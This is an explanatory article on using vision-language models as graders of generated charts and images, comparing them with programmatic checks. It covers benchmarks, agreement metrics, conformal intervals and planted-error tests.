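# Vision-language models as graders of charts and other generated artefacts: reliability, cost and comparison with programmatic checks

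## How a model grades a picture, and how code does it

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. To use one as a grader, a developer shows it a chart, web page or drawing that another model produced, along with the original request and some criteria, and asks for a score. A model used this way is called a judge, and the thing it grades is called an artefact. The older alternative is a programmatic check, which is code that reads the artefact's data, source or state and grades it by fixed rules.

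Models and code are used to grade charts because there are too many for people to check. *AIDABench* (Yang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 603 office data tasks, about a fifth of which call for a chart. With three attempts per task, that makes about 3,800 charts to grade. Training can require grading many more, since developers also use judges' scores as a reward when training models.

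### From a request to a score

*VisEval* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 2,524 chart requests in plain English. One request is for a bar chart, in ascending order, of the number of faculty members at each rank, split by gender. The data table includes one woman and seven men who are associate professors, and three women and twelve men who are assistant professors.

The model under test writes a short Python program for a plotting library such as Matplotlib, and a sandbox (an isolated environment) runs it. If the program crashes or doesn't draw a chart, it fails and grading stops. In the 2024 tests, 3% of GPT-4's Matplotlib programs failed at this step, as did 43% of those from CodeLlama-7B, a small open model. If the program works, the sandbox saves the picture for the judge to grade.

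*VisEval* used GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision model, as its judge. The prompt contained the request, the image, a readability scale from 1 to 5, a list of things to consider (layout, tick marks, labels, colours), two sample answers, and the findings of two earlier checks, one on overlapping or cut-off text and one on the axes. The prompt also instructed GPT-4V to ignore whether the data and the sorting were right, because code had already verified both and GPT-4V otherwise tended to mark correctly sorted charts as wrong.

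The model replies with a short reason and a score. GPT-4V gave a 2 to a bar chart of the number of web accelerators, saying that the axis showed decimals for whole-number counts and that some text ran off the canvas. Three visualisation experts gave the same chart a 2, a 3 and a 4. The expert who gave it a 3 had seen both faults but still found the chart understandable, while the one who gave it a 4 had noticed only the overflowing text. Readability therefore has no single correct score, so a model's score can only be compared with the range of scores people give.

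Later pipelines keep these steps and mainly change the rubric (the written criteria and scale) and how the final score is calculated. Yang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a checklist for each chart. An item scores 1 if the judge can verify from the image that it is satisfied, and 0 if it is not satisfied or can't be verified. The final score is 0.7 times the share of correctness items passed plus 0.3 times the share of readability items passed. A chart that passes four of five correctness items and three of four readability items would get 0.56 + 0.225, or about 0.79. *VegaChat* (2026) uses a coarser scheme that gives 0, 1 or 2 points on each of several dimensions, with the most weight on how the chart encodes the data.

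For generated drawings, the prompt in *RULER* (2026) tells the judge to give each rubric item a decimal score and to write its reason first. A language model generates text in sequence, so a reason written first can affect the score, whereas one written afterwards can only justify it. *Crafter* (2026), a system for making editable scientific figures, averages the overall scores of three judges (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro). If a judge gives a score below 3 out of 10, it scores the image again and the higher score counts. This is meant to smooth out erratic judgements on unfamiliar images, but it can only raise scores.

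A model generates its rating as text and assigns a probability to each possible rating, but readers can't tell from the rating alone how far to trust it. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of each rating on a 1-to-5 scale as judges graded written answers to questions about images. Gemini 2.5 Flash put more than 99% of its probability on a single rating in 83% of cases, but matched the human rating exactly in only 32% of cases.

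### The same chart, checked by code

A programmatic check starts from a different file. *VisEval* saves the faculty chart as SVG, a format that stores shapes and text as named elements instead of pixels. The code uses those names to recover the chart type, the height of every bar, the axes and the legend. It compares the type and then the values with a stored answer, ignoring the order of the values. If the values do not match, it swaps any roles that the request left open, such as which field goes on the axis and which becomes a colour, and compares again. Finally, it checks the sorting, which in a stacked bar chart depends on the total height of each stack. Other benchmarks compute their scores differently, but the same file still always gets the same verdict, and anyone can trace a fail to the line that caused it. However, the code in *VisEval* cannot parse some charts, such as those with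 two vertical axes, and counts them as failures by default.

### Why people want a judge

The axis swap in that check illustrates the main difficulty with grading by code, which is allowing for every valid variation. A reader could accept a chart with ranks along the axis and genders as colours, or the reverse, so experts had to mark which of these choices each request fixed. If a valid chart varies in a way nobody foresaw, the check wrongly fails it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes code-based graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, but brittle towards valid variations. It describes model-based graders as flexible and able to handle open-ended tasks, but non-deterministic, more expensive than code, and in need of calibration against people.

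Some faults also don't show up in what code usually checks. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChartJudgeBench* that different programs can draw equivalent charts, while a small change to one program can ruin the picture. A legend can cover half the lines without changing the underlying data. Comparing pixels with a correct image does not solve this, because the usual similarity measures are calculated over the whole picture and barely change when a single label is wrong.

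Code can check some visual faults that seem to need a model's judgement. *VisEval* first used GPT-4V to detect text running off the canvas, but found it too unreliable because the model sometimes completed a cut-off word and treated it as whole. The paper replaced GPT-4V for this check with code that simulates a browser and computes the position of every element. This code agreed with the experts on all 100 test charts.

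A model judge saves the labour of programming a check, but someone still has to decide what a correct chart would contain. A parser works for only one kind of file. *VegaChat* includes an image-based score because rival systems do not all produce the chart specifications that its code-based score reads, whereas every system produces a picture. In *AIDABench*, the judge's checklist comes from a correct answer that experts typically spent one to two hours per task writing and cross-checking.

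### Three ways to put the question

In single-answer scoring, the judge receives the request and one artefact and returns a score on a fixed scale. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) calls this the most common format in practice and distinguishes four levels of prompt structure: only the task and the output, a rubric, a set of named criteria, and named criteria with a rubric for each. With named criteria, the judge returns one score per criterion. The format needs only one call per artefact, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) warned that it may miss small differences between two outputs and that absolute scores are likely to shift if the judge model changes.

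In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two artefacts made for the same request and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie. This produces a ranking but no absolute grade, and the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for 10 charts to 4,950 for 100. The judge may also show position bias, which means favouring the first or second item whatever its quality. When Zheng and colleagues gave text judges two very similar answers and then swapped their order, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only when the two verdicts agree. Wu and colleagues apply this rule to charts, so random guessing would score 25% on their accuracy measure, compared with 50% for a single pass, and a judge that always picked the first chart would score zero.

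Reference-guided scoring gives the model a correct example to compare against. The clearest early evidence for it comes from grading text, where GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer to a mathematics question in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. For charts, the reference is usually another image. In one *ChartJudgeBench* prompt, the model receives the original chart and a generated copy, and is told to answer "Accept" only if the copy passes all four criteria (data, visual elements, text and visible defects).

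A reference image can mislead a grader when the request leaves room for choice. *Drawing Pandas* (2024), a benchmark of plotting code, had GPT-4o score each plot once against a reference image and once against the task text alone. Its developers thought the generated plots were often better than the references. One of them also scored plots by hand, and those scores followed the text-based grades more closely than the reference-based ones. Only one person did this scoring, but it is clear how a grader comparing a plot with a reference could treat an improvement as a deviation.

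### Where the practice came from

Language models were used to judge text before they were used to judge pictures. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues wanted to evaluate chat assistants on open-ended questions, and considered it extremely hard to write a rule-based program that could do this. They made the first systematic study of using language models as judges instead, and found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also found that model judges can show position bias (favouring an answer because of where it appears), can favour longer answers, and may favour their own output.

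In February 2024, *MatPlotAgent* (2024) had GPT-4V score generated scientific charts from 0 to 100 against a correct chart, to reduce manual evaluation. The same month, *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for judges that take images, with 4,414 image-instruction pairs from 14 datasets. When comparing two answers, GPT-4V agreed with human annotators 77% of the time with ties excluded and 64% with ties included. It did worse at scoring single answers and at ranking batches. However, it was grading written answers about images, some of which were charts, rather than charts that a model had generated. The results are therefore better evidence of how well a model checks a sentence against a picture than of how well it finds faults in a picture. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) names four further multimodal benchmarks that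 built on *MLLM-as-a-Judge*. The judges from 2023 and 2024 are now several generations old, so their scores are of historical interest.

### How to measure a grader

Testing a grader requires artefacts whose quality is already known, either because people have labelled them or because someone has deliberately added a fault, called a planted error, to a good artefact. The eight charts below and all their scores are invented. The judge passes any chart it scores 6 or more out of 10.

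| Chart | Truly correct? | Human score | Judge's score | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 10 | 10 | pass |
| B | yes | 9 | 9 | pass |
| C | yes | 8 | 5 | fail |
| D | yes | 7 | 8 | pass |
| E | no | 4 | 7 | pass |
| F | no | 3 | 6 | pass |
| G | no | 2 | 4 | fail |
| H | no | 1 | 3 | fail |

Valid acceptance, which many papers call recall, is the share of correct artefacts that the grader passes, here three of four, or 75%. False acceptance is the share of faulty artefacts that it passes, here two of four, or 50%. Some papers instead report specificity, which is one minus false acceptance. Neither rate means much without the other. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the open model DeepSeek-VL accepted all 156 faithful copies of a chart, for a valid acceptance of 100%, but it also accepted all 159 faulty copies.

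Precision is the share of passed artefacts that are correct, here three of five, or 60%. Unlike the other two measures, it depends on what share of the graded artefacts are correct. Suppose the same judge, which passes 75% of correct charts and 50% of incorrect ones, grades 100 charts. If 80 are correct, it passes 60 good charts and 10 bad ones, for a precision of 86%. If only 20 are correct, it passes 15 good and 40 bad, and precision drops to 27%. Precision and recall can also be calculated over single rubric items instead of whole charts, as in *IChart2Code* (2026), a benchmark of interactive charts. A judge that is right on most items can still be wrong about many whole charts.

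The remaining measures compare scores. Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between judge and human. The gaps in the table add up to 14, so the error is 14/8, or 1.75 points. Bias is the average gap with the signs kept. Here it is +1.0, so the judge scores one point higher than the human on average, although it scored chart C lower.

Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores rise and fall together in a straight line. Its numerator multiplies each chart's difference from the human mean (5.5) by its difference from the judge's mean (6.5) and adds up the products. Its denominator is the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences. The table gives 48/√(82 × 42) = 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect line and 0 no linear relation. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, uses only the order of the scores. The judge moves chart C from third place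 to sixth and moves D, E and F up by one each. If there are no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is each chart's change of place and n is the number of charts. This gives 1 − 72/504 = 0.86.

Both correlations are high for a judge that passes half of all faulty charts. They also don't depend on the scale of the scores. Halving every one of the judge's scores would leave both correlations unchanged, but it would raise the mean absolute error to 2.4 and fail all eight charts. Correlation and error can also rank real judges differently. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest Pearson correlation of three judges (0.46) but also the highest mean absolute error (1.12 on the five-point scale), while Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B had the lowest correlation (0.30) and the lowest error (1.01). Someone choosing the better of two models would want Gemini as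 the judge, though someone setting a pass mark might prefer Phi-4.

*MatPlotAgent* reports a correlation above 0.8 between GPT-4V and human scores, but each data point is the average over a random subset of charts. Averaging cancels many of the errors on single charts, so the correlation supports using the judge to compare two chart-making systems, but it is much weaker evidence that the judge can decide whether one particular chart is right.

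## Agreement with human raters

The most direct way to test a model as a judge is to compare its scores with people's scores for the same charts. For *VISJUDGE-BENCH*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 3,090 charts and dashboards through image search, using terms such as "professional" and "cluttered" to get both good and bad designs. Three crowdworkers rated each image from 1 to 5 on six dimensions: data fidelity, readability, insight, design style, composition and colour. An algorithm proposed ways to settle their disagreements, and three experts accepted, changed or rejected its proposals. An image's overall score is the average of its six ratings.

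GPT-4o adapted the questions to each image. For a bar chart of injury counts, the fidelity question was whether the axis started at zero and the bars were proportional to the values. A score of 1 meant major distortions, such as a cut-off axis that exaggerates differences.

### How close the scores come

Xie and colleagues had twelve general-purpose models score 648 of these images, ran each model three times and averaged the results. They also trained four small open models on 2,163 other images from the collection. The best of the four, VisJudge, was built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table shows results for seven of the judges. The human raters gave a mean score of 3.13.

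| Judge | Mean score | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Squared error after a shift | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.36 | 0.553 | 0.486 | 0.43 | 0.428 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 3.53 | 0.610 | 0.577 | 0.42 | 0.482 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 3.56 | 0.622 | 0.603 | 0.42 | 0.465 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 3.02 | 0.662 | 0.677 | 0.66 | 0.265 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 3.87 | 0.824 | 1.009 | 0.46 | 0.395 |
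| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 3.89 | 0.847 | 1.045 | 0.47 | 0.341 |
| VisJudge (2025) | 3.11 | 0.421 | 0.286 | 0.29 | 0.687 |

Someone who gave every image a 3.13 without looking at it would have a mean squared error of about 0.52, the variance of the human scores. GPT-5 had a slightly lower error, and the other eleven general-purpose models had higher errors.

That comparison makes the judges look slightly worse than they are, because much of their error is a constant offset. GPT-4o's scores are 0.40 points too high on average, which accounts for 0.40², or 0.16, of its squared error. The "after a shift" column subtracts this part, leaving the error a judge would have if all its scores were moved by the same amount to remove the offset. Most of the difference between the general-purpose judges then disappears, and GPT-4o has a marginally lower error than GPT-5, in line with its higher correlation.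 A developer could estimate the shift from a few dozen human scores, so consistently high scores are a smaller problem than the raw errors suggest.

Fine-tuning removed an offset and also improved correlation with the human scores. VisJudge has a much higher correlation than any general-purpose model, and the other three models that Xie and colleagues trained also improved (one went from 0.18 to 0.61). But VisJudge was trained on ratings from the same pool of raters that supplied the test scores, so some of its advantage may come from fitting how these particular people use the scale.

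Agreement with human raters varies across the six dimensions, and their ranking depends on whether agreement is measured by correlation or average error. Claude Sonnet 4's scores correlated better with human scores for data fidelity (0.39) than for composition (0.16), but its average error was also larger for fidelity (0.84 against 0.73). GPT-5 did worst on fidelity by both measures, and its fidelity scores for dashboards had almost no correlation with the human ones (−0.01). Even a good result on fidelity would be weak evidence that a judge can spot wrong numbers. The images came from the web without their data, so raters and models could look only for visible distortions, and both could give full marks to a neatly drawn chart of the wrong values.

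### Generous scores in a narrow range

Some model scores differ from the average human rating by more than a point. People gave one chaotic treemap, a chart made of nested rectangles, an average of 1.67. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave it 3.67 and cited its clear legend as a strength, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave it 3.08 and described its "excellent spatial organization". Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to score lower than people did. It gave 2.94 to a dashboard that people had rated 4.17, because of a single inconsistency in the data. A user who cares mainly about correct numbers might prefer Gemini's score.

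Feedback from generous judges can make charts worse. Xie and colleagues tested this with MatPlotAgent, a system that revises its plots in response to feedback, using seven models to write the plots. Feedback from Qwen2.5-VL-7B without fine-tuning lowered the average score by 2.4 points out of 100, and feedback from the ten times larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B lowered it by 0.6. Feedback from VisJudge raised it by 6.1.

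Judges also tend to use too little of the scale. In *Chart-to-Experience* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 216 people each rated six of 36 charts about house prices, COVID-19 or global warming. They scored each chart from 1 to 7 on seven qualities, including memorability, trustworthiness and comfort, so each chart received 36 ratings per quality. Three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.2-11B) then predicted how 216 invented people would rate the same charts.

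For a given topic and quality, the standard deviation of the human ratings ranged from 1.63 to 2.20 points, compared with 0.59 to 0.87 for GPT-4o and 0.55 to 0.87 for Claude. Both models also gave higher scores than people did on almost every quality.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models are less sensitive than people to differences in design. That is probably true, but human ratings vary both because the charts differ and because people disagree about the same chart, and the figures don't separate the two. A model that detected every difference between the charts would still produce tightly clustered ratings if the people it simulated all had similar tastes.

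### Comparing instead of scoring

Comparing the models' rankings of the charts with people's rankings is a better test of sensitivity. Kim and colleagues did this with Kendall's tau, the share of chart pairs that two sets of scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across the three models and seven qualities, tau ranged from −0.05 to 0.37. GPT-4o averaged 0.20, which means its scores ordered roughly 60% of pairs as people did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

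They then showed the models two charts at a time and asked which one ordinary people would rate higher. GPT-4o picked the right chart 70% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 69%, compared with about 63% when the charts were ordered by Claude's separate scores. These conversions ignore ties, so the size of the gain is approximate. Llama-3.2-11B got 52%, so asking for a comparison does not make a weak judge reliable.

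Accuracy depended heavily on how far apart the charts' average human ratings were. When the averages for comfort differed by 1.4 to 1.6 points, GPT-4o was right on all 28 pairs. Pairs with nearly equal averages are hard partly because the human order is uncertain. With 36 ratings per chart and a standard deviation of about 1.8, the difference between two averages has a standard error of around 0.4 points, so no judge could reach 100% on such pairs except by luck.

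Two charts account for many of the errors on wide gaps. The models' outputs described them as interesting and attractive, citing vivid colours and visual complexity, but most people found them hard to read, unpleasant or even "chaotic".

### Copies of an existing chart

Agreement is higher when the judge's task is narrower. In chart reproduction, a model receives a picture of a chart and writes code to redraw it, and the judge compares the copy with the original. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Aligned Multi-View Scripts for Universal Chart-to-Code Generation*, built a dataset for this task, Chart2NCode, with matching programs in Python, R and LaTeX. Following ChartMimic, an earlier benchmark, they had GPT-4o score each copy from 0 to 100 for similarity to the original in text, layout, chart type, data, style and clarity. Three people scored 300 copies by the same criteria. The correlation between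 GPT-4o's scores and the average human score was 0.74.

Two small open judges correlated with human scores nearly as well as GPT-4o did (0.74), at 0.70 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.67 for InternVL3.5-8B. Zhang and Liao take this as a sign that others can reproduce the evaluation without a commercial model. But the open judges' scores correlated much more closely with GPT-4o's (0.87 and 0.85) than with people's. If GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-8B made unrelated errors, their scores would correlate at only about 0.74 × 0.70, or 0.52. The models' scores therefore share something that the human scores lack. It could be a real quality that the noisy average of three raters misses, or a common blind spot, in which case adding a second model's score would help little.

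GPT-4o's average scores were also consistent, varying by less than 0.1 points for each programming language over five runs on the full test set. But an average over a thousand charts would be stable even if the scores for individual charts varied, and a judge can make the same mistake every time.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RealChart2Code*, report closer agreement still, on more complicated charts with several panels. Their judge is a panel of models that vote on eight criteria, giving 0, 1 or 2 points for each. They compared its verdicts with those of human experts on 600 outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Cohen's kappa. This statistic is not a correlation. It measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

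κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The panel's average kappa with the experts was 0.83, ranging from 0.72 for colour to 0.99 for layout. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If two graders each gave 2 points to 90% of charts and 0 to the rest, they would agree 82% of the time even if they scored at random, so agreement of 91% would give a kappa of only (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5.

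The rubric probably explains much of this. A chart with the wrong number of panels scores 0 for layout, which is easy to check. For colour, the grader has to decide whether a shade is indistinguishable from the original or slightly lighter, and agreement is lower. Crashes may also have raised agreement. Programs that crash score zero automatically, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's crashed on 11% to 26% of tasks, depending on the type. If the 600 outputs include crashes, they raise kappa without testing whether graders judge images the same way. Zhang and colleagues warn that the grading panel may miss small overlaps and slight colour differences.

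### What a correlation leaves out

Judges may be better at checking copies than at rating design, but comparing correlations across these studies does not establish this, because a correlation depends on the mix of charts as well as on the judge.

An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. People score four bad charts 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 10, and four good charts 7, 8, 9 and 10. A judge scores the bad ones 3, 2, 2 and 3, and the good ones 9, 8, 8 and 9. Its correlation with people is zero within each group but 72/√(82 × 74), or 0.92, over all eight charts. The judge can only distinguish terrible charts from good ones, so it can filter out failures but is useless for choosing among the outputs of a strong model that rarely produces a terrible chart.

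Pooling different types of item can raise a judge's correlation with human raters. VisJudge's correlation is 0.687 overall, but 0.577 for single charts, 0.565 for groups of charts and 0.375 for dashboards. People rated dashboards about 0.6 points higher than the other two types, so part of the overall correlation probably comes from the judge scoring dashboards higher too. In the Chart2NCode test, GPT-4o gave Python copies an average of 88 and LaTeX copies 74. The 300 copies that people scored came from all three languages, so differences between languages may have raised the correlation there as well. A narrow range of quality can lower the correlation. All 300 copies came from a single model, and a pool with both very weak and very strong models might have given a higher figure.

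A constant offset, like a change of scale, does not affect correlation. If the judge in the example added one point to every score, the correlation would still be 0.92, but two of the bad charts would reach a pass mark of 4, where none did before.

### Turning a score into an interval

Correlations and average errors describe a whole set of scores, but a user may want to know how far to trust one particular score of 4. Kumar and colleagues studied this in April 2026 using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a single score into a range.

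The method needs a calibration set, which is a number of items that both people and the judge have scored. In its simplest form, it takes the gap between the two scores for each item:

sᵢ = |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

Here yᵢ is the human score and ŷᵢ is the score predicted from the judge's output. The user chooses an acceptable miss rate α, such as 10%, and sorts the n gaps from smallest to largest. The gap in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, becomes the margin q. For a new item with a predicted score of ŷ, the interval is

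[ŷ − q, ŷ + q]

In an invented example with errors similar to those in the study, 19 calibration items have gaps between judge and human scores of 0 for six items, 1 for eight, 2 for four and 3 for one. With α = 0.10, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest gap is 2. If the judge gives a new item a 4 out of 5, the interval is 2 to 6, which is cut to 2 to 5 because the scale ends at 5. If the judge gives a 3, the interval is 1 to 5, which is uninformative because it covers the whole scale.

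The guarantee assumes that the new item comes from the same source as the 19 others. Its gap is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest of the 19 earlier gaps, however the errors are distributed. The old margin therefore no longer applies if the new charts differ in kind from the calibration charts or the developer switches to another judge.

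Kumar and colleagues compared eight versions of the method and mostly used one that lets the interval's width vary from item to item. A small neural network converts the probabilities that the judge assigns to the ratings 1 to 5 into a probability for each of 41 possible human scores, spaced an eighth of a point apart. In this version, the gap sᵢ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true human score, so a less likely score has a larger gap. The interval for a new item is the range of scores whose gaps do not exceed the calibrated limit.

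They applied this to 5,717 answers to questions about images from the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* benchmark. They used half the answers for calibration and half for testing, and repeated the split ten times. The judges were Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaVA-Critic-7B, a small open model trained to grade.

### What the judges got wrong

The three judges gave exactly the human rating for 32% to 34% of the answers and came within one point for 70% to 76%. Agreement within one point is a weak test on a five-point scale when more than half of the human ratings are 4 or 5. A grader that gave every answer a 4 would have matched the human rating exactly for 31% of the answers and come within one point for 76%. Unlike such a grader, the judges have some ability to tell answers apart, as their correlations with human ratings show.

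The errors were largest where people had given low ratings.

| Judge's average bias | All answers | Human rating 1 | Human rating 2 | Human rating 3 | Human rating 4 | Human rating 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.05 | +0.89 | +0.43 | +0.23 | −0.15 | −0.87 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | +0.38 | +1.73 | +1.21 | +0.79 | +0.10 | −0.74 |
| Phi-4 (15B) | +0.08 | +1.98 | +1.13 | +0.34 | −0.35 | −1.04 |

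Phi-4's overall bias is close to zero only because it scores bad answers too high and excellent ones too low, and these errors cancel out. It gave a 4 or 5 to 47% of the answers that the human had rated 1. LLaVA-Critic did so for 37% and Gemini for 17%.

Some of this pattern is unavoidable, because a judge can only err upwards when the correct rating is 1 and only downwards when it is 5. Random mistakes alone would therefore produce errors with these signs, but they would not explain why Phi-4 is twice as far off as Gemini on the worst answers. That difference matters more than the overall bias to someone who uses a judge to catch failures.

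The intervals show that a single model score narrows down the human rating very little. They contained the human rating about 90% of the time, as intended, but their average width was 3.05 points for LLaVA-Critic, 3.13 for Phi-4 and 2.85 for Gemini, on a 1-to-5 scale that spans only 4 points. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the ends to whole ratings, 69% of LLaVA-Critic's intervals covered the entire scale.

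The 90% coverage is also an average over all answers. For answers that the human rated 1, LLaVA-Critic's unadjusted intervals contained that rating only 53% of the time, so the guarantee is weakest for the bad outputs that a grader most needs to catch.

### Why a judge can order charts that it cannot score

The widths vary a good deal across the benchmark's 14 sets of questions. The percentages below are LLaVA-Critic's width divided by the range of 4.

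| Questions about | LLaVA-Critic's correlation | LLaVA-Critic's width | Share of range | Phi-4's width | Gemini's width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics (AesBench) | 0.40 | 2.08 | 52% | 1.98 | 2.14 |
| Wikipedia images (WIT) | 0.16 | 2.38 | 60% | 2.48 | 2.39 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 0.51 | 3.08 | 77% | 3.52 | 2.83 |
| Mathematics (MathVista) | 0.38 | 3.37 | 84% | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| Infographics (InfographicsVQA) | 0.41 | 3.50 | 88% | 3.58 | 2.93 |

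The paper's abstract gives lower shares, about 40% for aesthetics and 70% for charts and mathematics, because it divides by five, the number of ratings, instead of four, the distance from the lowest rating to the highest. Not all questions about looks are easy to grade. A second set in the same category, about AI-generated images, had a width of 3.41.

ChartQA is the odd case. LLaVA-Critic's correlation with people was higher there than on any of the other 13 sets, and yet its intervals covered three quarters of the scale. On the Wikipedia images the correlation was close to zero and the intervals were narrower. Kumar and colleagues call this ranking-scoring decoupling and measure it with the formula

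gap = |r| − (1 − w/4)

where r is the correlation and w is the average width. ChartQA gets 0.507 − 0.23, or +0.28, and the Wikipedia images get −0.24. Their explanation is that ranking requires only the right order, whereas scoring requires the right distances too.

A judge can rank answers perfectly and still score them badly, for example by turning human ratings of 1, 3 and 5 into 3, 3.5 and 4. But this cannot be the main reason for the wide intervals, because calibration fits the relationship between the judge's output and human ratings and would correct any consistent compression of the scale. Intervals are wide after calibration when people gave different ratings to answers for which the judge gave the same output.

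At a correlation of 0.507, knowing the judge's score narrows the range of likely human ratings by only 14%, because a straight-line prediction leaves √(1 − r²), or 0.86, of the original spread. If people's ratings of the chart answers varied widely to begin with, the range stays wide. Ratings of the Wikipedia images presumably varied less, so their range could be fairly narrow even if the judge's scores added almost no information.

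The same arithmetic weakens the claim that the judge "can rank". If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.507 would mean that the judge put about two pairs in three in the right order, close to the 70% that Kim and colleagues found when they asked for comparisons directly. Such a judge will often pick the worse of two similar charts, even if its averages over many charts are good enough to compare two systems.

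Kumar and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison where intervals are wide. The *Chart-to-Experience* results support this for the two stronger judges, although those judges predicted people's impressions of a chart, not whether it was correct.

### How far the intervals carry over

The study's ChartQA figures are weaker evidence about grading charts than they may seem, because the judges scored written answers about charts rather than generated charts. Only one person rated each answer. If that person was careless or unusually strict, the interval had to widen to cover the difference, even where the judge was right. The judges were two small open models and a fast commercial model from 2025, so the interval widths don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 could achieve. Even among these three, Gemini had clearly narrower intervals for infographics than the other two.

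Results depend heavily on the task and the labels. A second dataset, *Polaris*, contains 8,726 image captions, each with an average rating from several people. LLaVA-Critic matched the rating exactly for 81% of them, with a correlation of 0.91. Its intervals averaged 0.68 points wide, or 17% of the range. With the same judge and method, the intervals on the mixed questions were 4.5 times as wide.

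Kumar and colleagues credit the clearer task and the cleaner labels, but the task, the labels and the mix of captions all changed at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects. LLaVA-Critic recognised 99.6% of the captions that people rated 1, but was right on no more than 64% at any other rating. It gave a 1 to 74% of the captions that people rated 2. Its overall accuracy of 81% implies that at least 47% of the captions were rated 1. This large share of easily recognised bad captions raises the correlation, as the four terrible charts did in the example above.

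Phi-4 did poorly even with clean labels. On a sample of 924 *Polaris* captions, it had a correlation of 0.13 and an average interval width of 3.60, despite being twice the size of LLaVA-Critic. Combining judges did not help on the mixed questions, where calibrating with all three judges' probabilities gave wider intervals (3.14) than calibrating with Gemini's alone (2.85).

Calibrating separately for easy, medium and hard sets of questions helped. It narrowed the whole-rating intervals by 17% for the easy sets and widened them by 4% for the hard sets, where the shared margin had missed more of the human ratings. A developer who wants intervals for charts should therefore pay people to rate some charts and calibrate on those. In this study, about 1,700 rated answers were enough to keep coverage at 89%, close to the 90% target.

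## Tests with known errors

When a judge and a human rater disagree about a chart, either could be wrong. If researchers plant the errors themselves, they know the right verdict in advance.

### Damaged pictures and damaged answers

In April 2026, Khan and colleagues released FOCUS, a benchmark of more than 4,000 altered outputs. They started with 600 questions about images and 750 requests to draw one. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the good answers and Gemini 3 Pro Image drew the good pictures. The same two models then introduced errors of 40 types, for instance by turning a red car blue or changing "COFFEE" on a shop sign to "COEFEE". Human annotators compared every altered version with its original and discarded the ones that were nonsensical or too obvious. They also labelled harmless changes, such as paraphrases, which serve as a control because they should not affect a verdict.

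The four judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, all at their highest reasoning setting. A judge misses an error in single-answer scoring if its score stays the same, in a pairwise comparison if it does not pick the original as the sole winner, and in scoring with a reference if it gives the damaged version a perfect score. The table shows the range across the four judges for generated pictures.

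| How the judge graded | Planted errors missed | Harmless changes that affected the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One score, plain prompt | 46–55% | 32–45% |
| One score for each named criterion | 33–47% | 40–57% |
| Comparison, plain prompt | 32–36% | 65–80% |
| Comparison by named criteria | 18–26% | 81–89% |
| Score against a reference picture | 22–30% | 64–70% |

Judges missed 32–44% of errors in written answers with a plain single score and 12–16% with comparison by named criteria. A general rubric without named criteria did not help in either case. Khan and colleagues recommend comparison by named criteria as the most reliable format.

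The last column of the table weakens that recommendation. With plain single scores, GPT-5.4 changed its score for 46% of the planted errors and 37% of the harmless changes, so a changed score is only slight evidence that the judge detected an error. Naming the criteria raised these figures to 66% and 57%, which left the difference at nine points.

When judges compared two equally good pictures by named criteria, they still picked a winner at least 81% of the time. Under the paper's definition of this measure, the winner was the original. GPT-5.4 preferred the original to 76% of the faulty pictures and to 88% of the harmless variants. Some of its apparent skill at finding errors may therefore be skill at recognising edited pictures. Alternatively, some changes that the annotators called harmless may have made the pictures slightly worse. Either way, a developer who compares two equally good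 charts should expect the judge to express a clear preference, and running each comparison in both orders did not prevent this.

### The errors that judges miss

In pictures, the hardest errors to catch were violations of physics and common sense, such as a shadom that points towards the light or a glass that falls without breaking. The easiest were clashes of style, such as photorealistic people in a flat cartoon. Misspelt text was unusually hard to catch when the judge had a reference picture. In written answers, single-answer scoring was weakest on wrong objects, wrong attributes and lost context, which can all occur in a sentence that still reads well.

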